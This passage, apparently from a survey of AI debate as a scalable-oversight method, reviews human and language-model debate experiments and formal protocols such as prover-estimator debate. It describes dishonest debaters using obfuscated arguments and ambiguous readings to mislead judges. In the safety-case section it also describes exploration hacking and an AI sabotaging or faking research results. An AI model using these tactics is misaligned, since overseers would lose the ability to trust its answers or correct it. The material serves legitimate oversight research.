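The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can be long too, and a mistake in any of dozens of steps could invalidate them. The liar can therefore say that the honest argument must contain an error. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater says that a standard test shows the number is not prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The liar says that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would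 have to factor the number to know which. The liar can likewise say that the honest debater's proof contains an error that is hard to find.

The judge sees similar debates in both cases, because any step of the honest argument turns out to be right when checked, and so does nearly any step of the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might see through this example, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. They found no such clue in the physics arguments. In the honest arguments that they partly wrote out, the debaters' estimates for a single step differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

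The trouble is that experts can know things they cannot prove to a layperson. A physicist may be rightly confident, from having solved many problems, that one approach works better than another. Justifying that judgment without relying on experience may take an argument so large that even the physicist cannot check it for errors.

The team could not declare success, because it wanted rules that worked even on the hardest questions and against the most devious liars, and it had found a dishonest strategy that it could not rule out. Debate was supposed to let people trust arguments much too large to check, because the debaters would know where to look for flaws. If the debaters don't know, a judge can trust only an argument small enough for a random search to find the flaw, or one whose conclusion would hold even if a few steps were wrong. But if an argument is small enough to search thoroughly,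 both sides could write it out in full and have a trained model check every step, without a debate. Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope "overly optimistic" and expected the same limit to affect amplification, since a person might split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer.

But the evidence for the problem was informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had written some of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that someone who practised could produce them regularly. Barnes did not think they had shown this in a way that should convince others, and wanted somebody to test whether judges could tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Even a failure to produce such arguments might not prove much, because AIs trained to win debates could become much better at it than people. Theorists have since designed debate rules, described in the next section,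 that deal with the problem under certain assumptions.

### Two studies in which the arguments did not help

The New York University group returned to the kind of comparison that OpenAI had abandoned. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has a known correct answer, and a person who hasn't read the passage usually can't work it out.

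Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debates with only one turn. For each question they kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong one. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, which was five times larger for a wrong answer because those are harder to defend.

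The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. They had 90 seconds to answer each question with the whole story on the screen, which was too little time to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations for both answers, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each question.

Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. Parrish and colleagues divided the questions into three groups by how they had chosen the wrong answer. Across the groups, accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with quotations, and 68% to 72% with quotations and arguments. In a survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Ignoring them made no significant difference to accuracy.

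Time pressure was one possible reason that debate did not help, but pilot tests with 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same results. Another possible reason was that neither side had to reply to the other, so a misleading argument went unanswered. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need a second turn.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adding rebuttals would help judges answer correctly. Ten new writers added a rebuttal to each of the earlier arguments. The researchers recruited 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them five minutes per judgement instead of 90 seconds. Judges could also decline to answer. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and rebuttals.

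These small drops were not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without them (13.7%). Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the failure either, since raters scored a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average.

Both experiments tested whether arguments help a reader who already has the story and the best quotations from each side. It was hard for arguments to show a benefit under these conditions, because a judge could do fairly well by skimming. A person supervising an AI that knows far more than they do would have less to rely on besides the arguments.

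### Experienced debaters against a single consultant

Michael and colleagues kept the source of the stories but changed almost everything else. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Participants both debated and judged, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

The judge never saw the story. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software had checked against the text. They wrote their opening statements at the same time, so that neither could frame the question first. After each round, the judge could ask questions or say what still seemed doubtful, and gave a probability for each answer. The judge then either stopped or asked for another round, so a debater could never be sure that a lie would go unanswered.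 Judges competed on a leaderboard with this score:

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who was immediately certain and right would score 0, and one who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. Each extra round lowered the score by 0.05, which discouraged judges from drawing out the whole story.

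Consultancy, the baseline that Michael and colleagues devised for this study, followed similar rules. The lone consultant got twice the space, so judges saw as much text per round as in a debate. Consultancy therefore kept the expert, the quotations and the conversation, and removed only the opponent.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

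Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, a problem they expected to get worse with more skilled deceivers. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other. They considered these errors easier to fix, with better debaters or a rule requiring a second round. But more skill would also help the dishonest debater, and they acknowledged that only further experiments could show which side would gain more.

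| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Only what the debaters quote |
| Length of debate | One argument each | An argument and a rebuttal each | As long as the judge wants |
| Can the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison | Same quotations, no arguments | Same quotations, no arguments | One expert, right half the time |
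| Judge's accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 72.2% | 84% |
| Judge's accuracy in the comparison | 72–74% | 74.8% | 74% |

Michael and colleagues thought their longer debates, the judge's questions and the hidden story explained their different result. Any of these could matter, but the researchers changed all three at once, so nobody can say which did. The two studies also differed in what they compared. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared two arguing experts with one. A debate could beat a single consultant who lies half the time and still be no better than a page of well-chosen quotations. Michael and colleagues didn't test quotations alone, so their study can't rule this out. The absolute accuracies aren't comparable either, because the questions and judges differed.

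### How strong the 2023 result is

The statistical evidence for the ten-point advantage is weak, as some readers pointed out when the study appeared. Michael and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.04, meaning that if debate and consultancy were equally good, chance alone would produce such a result about 4% of the time. Researchers conventionally call anything below 5% significant. The published percentages are rounded, so 84% of 154 debates could mean 129 or 130 correct verdicts. With 71 correct verdicts in 96 consultancies, a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for 129 and about 0.04 for 130, so the significance of the result may depend on a single verdict. The data are consistent with a true advantage of anywhere from about zero to about 20 points.

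The study had four conditions, including two with GPT-4, which made six pairs to compare. Only human debate and human consultancy differed significantly in accuracy. The researchers did not correct for making several comparisons, and a strict correction would have required a p-value below about 0.008. Debates began in February 2023, but the team developed consultancy only in June, when participants had plenty of practice with debate and were still learning how to question a consultant. That could have made debate look better than it was.

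Michael has replied that the team expected this difference before they started and treated it as their main comparison, so it wasn't a lucky result picked out of six. The difference also remained significant, though only just (p = 0.0487), in an analysis that allowed for differences in judges' skill. Larger samples were hard to collect because each debate took about two hours of people's time, and the whole study took nearly a year from the first pilots. The gap in knowledge was also small, since a person can read one of these stories in about half an hour. That let a persistent judge do fairly well against a consultant, and Michael expects debate to help more when the gap is larger.

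Other results favour debate more clearly. The difference in length was highly significant, and judges' stated confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies. Under the study's scoring formula, judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored better than the average consultancy judge and only slightly worse than the average debate judge. The scores are low partly because the formula heavily penalises confident wrong answers.

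The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged, which Michael and colleagues took as a sign that more careful judging could raise the average. However, both were co-authors of the study, and picking out the best performers afterwards makes any method look better. The researchers estimated that the highest accuracy anyone could expect was about 92.5%, because debaters thought some of the official answers were doubtful or wrong. The 84% average fell short of OpenAI's 2019 target of more than 90%, but that target was close to the estimated maximum for these questions.

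In the later talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael presented the result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models are strong enough debaters, but noted that it covers only one kind of task. The study is also weak evidence about obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find them to be a significant problem, but in their debates an honest debater who had read the story could usually answer a false claim by quoting the text. The physics debaters had no such text and had to defend long chains of reasoning. Michael and colleagues also warned that their debaters might have missed a winning dishonest strategy, and that finding it might take AIs trained to win.

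## What mathematics shows about debate

The original theory of debate assumes that a debater who knows an argument is wrong can find the mistake. This assumption fails for the obfuscated arguments that the OpenAI team ran into. Theorists have since tried to prove that debate works without this assumption and several others. Each result drops some of the idealised assumptions in the 2018 theorem but keeps others or adds new conditions.

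### P, NP and PSPACE

Computational complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square. For an input of 100 symbols, the square is 10,000 steps. An algorithm that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about a million trillion trillion, would not finish in any practical amount of time.

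- **P** contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, such as sorting a list.
- **NP** contains the problems for which such an algorithm can check a proof that the answer is yes. Solving a large sudoku may be hard, but checking a completed grid is easy.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns.

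PSPACE includes everything in P and NP, and computer scientists expect it to be much larger than either.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, which reads a statement and declares it true or false. If H answers questions alone, it can settle only problems in P. If an AI supplies evidence for H to check, the pair can settle problems in NP. Adding an opponent goes further, because Alice must now make a statement that survives every reply Bob could give. With more turns, the condition for Alice to win becomes:

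$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$$

Alice can make a statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), Alice has an answer (*x*₂), and so on, until the judge H accepts Alice's claim about the question *q*. By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be put in this form with a polynomial number of turns. So for any such problem, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

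### Counting primes with a judge who can barely count

Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. Alice must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is false. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob picks |
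|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but one of her two counts would still have been wrong, because correct counts would have added up to six. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have found no false half to pick.

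The judge has to check four sums and one number. Each doubling of the range adds one round, so a range of about a billion takes 30 rounds. The steps needed by the fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cited grow roughly with the square root of the range, so no computer could finish for numbers hundreds of digits long.

The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. This version requires each step to have only one possible outcome.

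Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They argued that a weak supervisor need not, in principle, limit what an AI can learn to do. The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could pick the false half only because he knew the true count for each half.

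Barnes and colleagues worked out what happens if the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate the rest. Suppose both debaters know the total and the liar overstates it by eight. The liar estimates each half and adds about four to each estimate, then about two to each quarter, and so on. Neither half looks worse than the other, so Bob has to pick at random. If the estimates are good, the argument contains only about eight errors. If those errors are spread over 1,024 short ranges, Bob would reach one of them less than 1% of the time.

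### A judge with limited patience

The 2018 theorem lets the designer choose a judge that suits the problem and make the debate as long as that judge needs. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey instead studied a judge who has prior beliefs and hears only a fixed number of arguments.

The model generalises the digit experiment. Both debaters know a long list of facts about the world, and each may reveal up to *N* of them. They cannot lie about a fact, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. The judge updates beliefs correctly, but treats the facts as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring that the debaters chose them to win. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

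If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, the true answer wins, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on *N* + 1 facts, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey described three ways this can happen.

Some questions favor one side of a debate, even when that side is wrong. For example, a bridge might be safe only if all ten of its parts are sound. The judge gives each part an independent 50% chance of being sound, and each debater may reveal five facts. If the bridge is safe, the honest debater can show that five parts are sound, while the liar talks about something else. The judge still doesn't know about the other five parts, and so puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 1 in 32.

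In other cases, the answer stays uncertain until the end. If the question is whether the number of faulty parts is odd, a judge who has seen nine of the ten parts is still at 50%. The liar can also stall by raising an apparent problem with an equally obscure solution, which the honest debater then has to spend one or more turns explaining.

Kovařík and Carey suggested a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the correct answer. If the result changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order, as it did in the digit game without precommitment, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. The order makes no difference when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each debater then reveals the strongest evidence for their side, and the judge's error depends on how much evidence each side had to leave out.

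These results still assume perfect debaters who know every relevant fact. They do not cover debates in which debaters make broad claims and then have to defend them, a feature Kovařík and Carey thought was probably critical to debate's success.

### Arguments too large to write down

A debate in the 2018 theorem can handle very long computations, but only if the judge can read a full description of the computer's memory at any one moment. Otherwise Alice can only vaguely describe the memory at the computation's midpoint. After Bob chooses which half of the computation to attack, she can fill in the details in whatever way makes that half correct.

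Cross-examination prevents this because Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved at the start of the debate, for any digit in the memory. Unless the copies contradict one another, Alice has in effect committed to one complete description, and Bob can work out which half of it is false.

Barnes and colleagues reported that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. Alice commits to the whole proof, but nobody has to write it out or read it.

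The result still requires debaters that have unlimited computing power and know everything their opponents know. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game had no equilibrium, which would leave training without a stable end point. A debater has to coordinate with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates have no private way to agree on a move, and they lose if their moves differ.

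### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, November 2023) gave the first formal guarantee for an honest debater with realistic computing power. The method is "doubly-efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge do a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

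Some mathematical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box, which can answer questions but has no known formula. Some famous theorems about checking the work of a single powerful computer, called a prover, fail when the computation depends on a black box. Using two competing debaters avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-prover methods to computations that consult a black box, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

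The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the entire argument.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, with the help of a fixed number of human judgements.

An honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than it takes to carry out the argument, and the amount of human judgement needed does not grow with the argument's length. A liar cannot hide a flaw among claims that nobody can check, because every step must be small enough for a person to judge and the opposing debater has time to go through them all.

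People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which Alice predicts how people will judge each step. In their example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the organisers ask human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

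Small errors in the predictions for many steps could add up to a wrong conclusion, so this version needs a further condition. If every prediction is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* times that amount. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this figure.

The number of human judgements does not depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. In the published protocol, the judge samples 192*d*² log 100 opinions about the disputed step, where *d* is about 150*K*. If *K* is 1, that is about 20 million opinions. A tighter proof might reduce the number, but the theorem does not show that debate needs few human judgements in practice.

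Doubly-efficient debate also covers fewer problems than the original. It requires Alice to write out a complete argument that a person could check with enough time. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting every part in enough detail to answer any possible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assumed that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately. They allowed for random disagreement among people, but left open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

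### An answer to obfuscated arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that follow a single branch of a large argument. In earlier versions, Bob had to find the false subclaim in Alice's argument. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to say how likely each one is to be true:

1. Alice (the prover) answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob (the estimator) gives a probability that the answer is yes.
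2. Alice splits the argument into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, until a person can judge the claim that remains.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

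In an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims that must all be true, both debaters might know that one is false but not which. Under the old rules, Bob would have had a one in ten chance of choosing the false one. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but implies that the argument as a whole is wrong.

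Suppose a person can check the subclaims directly, and Alice picks one and says that the 90% estimate is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true, and Alice gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false, and she loses 0.9. On average, she gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

But Bob can use the same reply against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can say that exactly one is false, and each of his probabilities will be off by only 0.1 even though his conclusion is wrong. If neither debater could tell which subclaim of an obfuscated argument was false, that argument would look the same as a sound one. The protocol therefore favours arguments that do not depend on every subclaim being exactly right.

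Brown-Cohen and colleagues called this property stability. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time.

Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 60 out of 90 studies support it, 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Each supporting study would need a 25% chance of being wrong to make that certain, so ρ is 4. With 900 studies, ρ would still be 4 if two thirds supported the drug.

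If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly, she earns a positive reward on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. To use it, Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob responds to it. In that equilibrium, Alice answers nearly every question correctly as long as she can make stable arguments for nearly all of them.

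An honest Alice will lose if she has only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered this a loss of usefulness rather than safety. They suggested using computer-checkable proofs for mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

Stability also affects how many debates training needs, because the reward for honesty shrinks as ρ grows. With four levels of subclaims and a ρ of 4, a useful signal takes on the order of 4⁴, or 256, debates. Under the old rules, with 20 subclaims per level and a Bob who picks at random, catching one flaw would take around 20⁴, or 160,000, debates.

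The theorem has important limits:

- The bound on Bob's computing power grows by a factor of eight with every extra subclaim in a round. Ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, so Alice has to split arguments into only a few parts at a time.
- The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody can run this procedure, and the proof does not show that training would find the strategy.
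- The guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for every debate.
- Human judgement in the last round has to be right.

An earlier version of the main theorem was also wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the six co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the version dated July 2026 contains the corrected proof.

### Learning what the judge will accept

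All these results describe debaters who already play well. Lechner and colleagues asked how debaters would learn to. In their model, the debaters know only that the judge is one of a known set of possible judges. A Proposer answers a question and a Responder tries to refute the answer. Both see the verdict but never learn whether the answer was right.

Lechner and colleagues showed that training each debater to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case can fail. In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and the Proposer can use one of two arguments. The judge rules correctly after one argument, whatever the Responder says, but believes the Responder after the other. The Proposer does not know which is which, so it starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only after a loss.

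If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, there is a one in four chance that the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the argument after which the judge believes the Responder. Because the Responder agrees, the judge approves the wrong answer, and the Proposer keeps giving it forever. A Responder that always disagreed would expose the mistake at once. But a perfect Proposer wins every debate whatever the Responder does, so a Responder that optimizes for the worst case has no reason to disagree.

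A better measure, which Lechner and colleagues called regret, counts only the losses a debater could have avoided. Even by this measure, they found a case in which opposing debaters could be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperated to learn the judge's standards made at most one mistake. They suggested that training with cooperating AIs deserves more attention. However, cooperation relies on both AIs acting in good faith, and debate was meant to work without that.

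They also dropped the assumption that the judge is always right. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, each piece of wrong feedback causes about one extra mistake in the long run. In debate, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*, where *d* is the number of mistakes the best cooperating debaters would make with a perfect judge. The debaters' error rate may therefore never fall as low as the judge's.

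The researchers constructed these worst cases, and real judges may be easier to learn from. But the cases show that a rule that works when the judge is known may not work for training.

### What theory leaves to experiment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. They planned to train this AI by prover-estimator debate. Their argument needs four claims:

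| Claim | Support the developer could give | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well | A proof that good strategies exist, and signs that training has stopped improving the AI | Training may settle on a worse strategy, or the AI may hold back |
| An AI that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A proof about the debate rules | Real arguments may be unstable, or human judges may make systematic mistakes |
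| The AI stays honest in use | Continued debate training while the company uses the AI | Updates may come too rarely |
| The remaining errors cannot cause serious harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The AI may become more capable, or coordinate errors over time |

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make a strong version of this argument with current techniques. They listed questions for experiments: whether debate improves performance, whether training reliably reaches equilibrium, whether instability is a real problem, and whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted. They noted that most earlier experiments had used one set of reading questions and explored arguments in little depth.

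An open question for debate was how often people make systematic mistakes, and on what subjects. Random mistakes should average out over training, but an AI could learn to exploit systematic ones. In mathematics, researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers, although people who judge mathematics well may still judge other subjects badly.

Another concern is exploration hacking, where an AI avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce it. For example, it might never use an effective counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear to have finished even though better play was possible. Buhl and colleagues proposed training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward does not fall much, this gives some evidence that Alice was not holding back. They had no reliable way to rule the problem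 out.

Some correct judgments may also be hard to defend step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which project will succeed. Because prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, Alice may be able to give the same word different meanings in different subclaims. Buhl and colleagues hoped that later rules would combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

### Did experiments have to wait for the theory?

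The obfuscated arguments problem had no formal answer for years. Barnes noticed it in 2019, and Barnes and Christiano described it publicly in December 2020. Doubly-efficient debate avoided it in November 2023, but only for arguments that Alice can write out in full. Prover-estimator debate, which appeared in June 2025, was the first of these protocols to address the problem while still following a single branch. Its proof later needed correcting.

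Researchers can train debaters and look for obfuscated arguments without knowing how to prevent them, so experiments did not have to wait for an answer. Finding out how often these arguments occur would have helped theorists decide how much the problem mattered. The reading experiments at New York University went ahead while the problem was unsolved. Theorists also cannot prove whether people make systematic mistakes or whether ordinary training finds good strategies.

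Experimenters lacked rules designed to make obfuscated arguments lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues drew three practical recommendations from their 2025 protocol, none of which requires the full mathematical version. The first is to give the debaters different jobs, with one proposing and defending a solution and the other looking for flaws. The second is to ask for explicit probabilities. The third is to update the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always learns against a critic that has had time to adapt.

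## Debates between language models, judged by weaker models and by people

Researchers began staging debates between language models in 2023, well before theorists published prover-estimator debate. Most of these experiments used debate only at inference time, without training the models on the judges' verdicts. Debate usually helped judges who could not see the source text. When judges could see everything the debaters could, it helped some, made no difference to others and misled a few.

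### Whether Claude 2 could debate at all

In autumn 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic published a progress update on whether models like the company's Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had run into trouble because the models did not engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore shortened the debate to one opening statement from each side. Neither debater saw the other's statement, so they could try to anticipate objections but could not respond to the ones their opponent made.

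The questions came from QuALITY, the set of story questions that the New York University group had used. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge could not. Software checked every quotation against the passage, and the judge was prompted to trust only those that matched.

Radhakrishnan wanted evidence from small-scale tests before training the models to debate. The debaters had to argue sensibly for wrong answers as well as right ones, and they had to win more debates when they used the most convincing of several drafts. A judge who read the debate also had to be more accurate than a "blind" judge, who saw only the question and the two answers. The models met these conditions, and the team then trained them.

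Before training, the judge answered 73.1% of 500 held-out questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the blind judge. The team then trained the judge on correct answers while the debaters learned from its verdicts, and after 50 steps the judge reached 77.7%. A blind judge trained on the same questions stayed at about 67%. These figures pool debaters of different strengths and cover only one kind of question. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan thought this had more to do with the limits of current models than with debate itself.

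The update is direct evidence that weak models held back some tests. Claude 2 could write a good opening statement, but the company's models had not yet managed a real exchange of arguments.

### Hidden stories, with 76% and 88% accuracy

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They kept the hidden stories and the checked quotations but used stronger debaters, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters wrote at the same time, with up to 150 words each per round. A consultant had up to 300, so judges read about the same amount either way.

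The questions had clear answers but were hard to guess. Every reader with unlimited time had answered them correctly, while fewer than half of those given 45 seconds with the story had. In the main test, each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
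|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimated) |

The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, so its only disadvantage was not seeing the story. Without help it did no better than guessing. The human results come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the main test. The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, so comparisons with it are less exact than the one between debate and consultancy.

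With people as judges, debate beat consultancy by ten points, the same margin that Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters, but this time the evidence was stronger. The p-value was 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts and 0.048 when they could question the debaters during the debate. Judges were no more accurate when they could ask questions. Michael and colleagues had found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Khan and colleagues ran several smaller experiments before the main one, changing the prompts, models and length limits. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that compared them, including the first, which used GPT-4 without choosing among drafts.

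Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read all the transcripts that led to mistakes. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, although the story often contained a decisive one. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%.

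Khan and colleagues also tested which part of the debate helped the model judge. On these questions, the judge was least accurate when the debaters could only argue, because the liar could invent a different story. It was more accurate with arguments and quotations, and most accurate with well-chosen quotations alone. The human study did not compare quotations alone with a debate.

Two opponents still chose the quotations, each looking for passages that would help its own side. The experiment therefore closely resembles the 2018 digit game, where the players could show only true pixels. It gives more support to the idea that opponents are good at finding evidence than to the idea that a judge can follow their reasoning about it.

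### Nine tasks, most with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the gain would persist when the judge lacked ability instead of information. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and made about five million calls to language models. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B).

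Three of the tasks had a text that only the debaters could read. Five had nothing hidden and covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The last one used pictures that both the debaters and the judge could see.

Debate beat consultancy throughout. It also beat answering alone when there was a hidden text, except with Gemma 7B as judge, so the result of Khan and colleagues extended to other texts and other models. But every judge did better still when it read the text itself. On the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the comparison with answering alone depended on the judge:

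| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak a judge to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. They considered the two judges between them in ability the most informative, and debate helped those two little or not at all. One p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons is weak evidence of a gain.

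They then read 24 transcripts in which the strongest judge was wrong. In 11 of the 12 mistakes on logic problems, the judge had reasoned badly, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. Six of the 12 mistakes on questions about misconceptions involved an ambiguous question, and the dishonest debater had won by choosing the reading that suited its answer. OpenAI's human debaters had used a similar trick with the word "displacement".

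Changing the set-up did not help much. One round worked as well as three. Choosing the best of four drafts made debaters more persuasive but did not make judges significantly more accurate. Telling the judge to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or did harm, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

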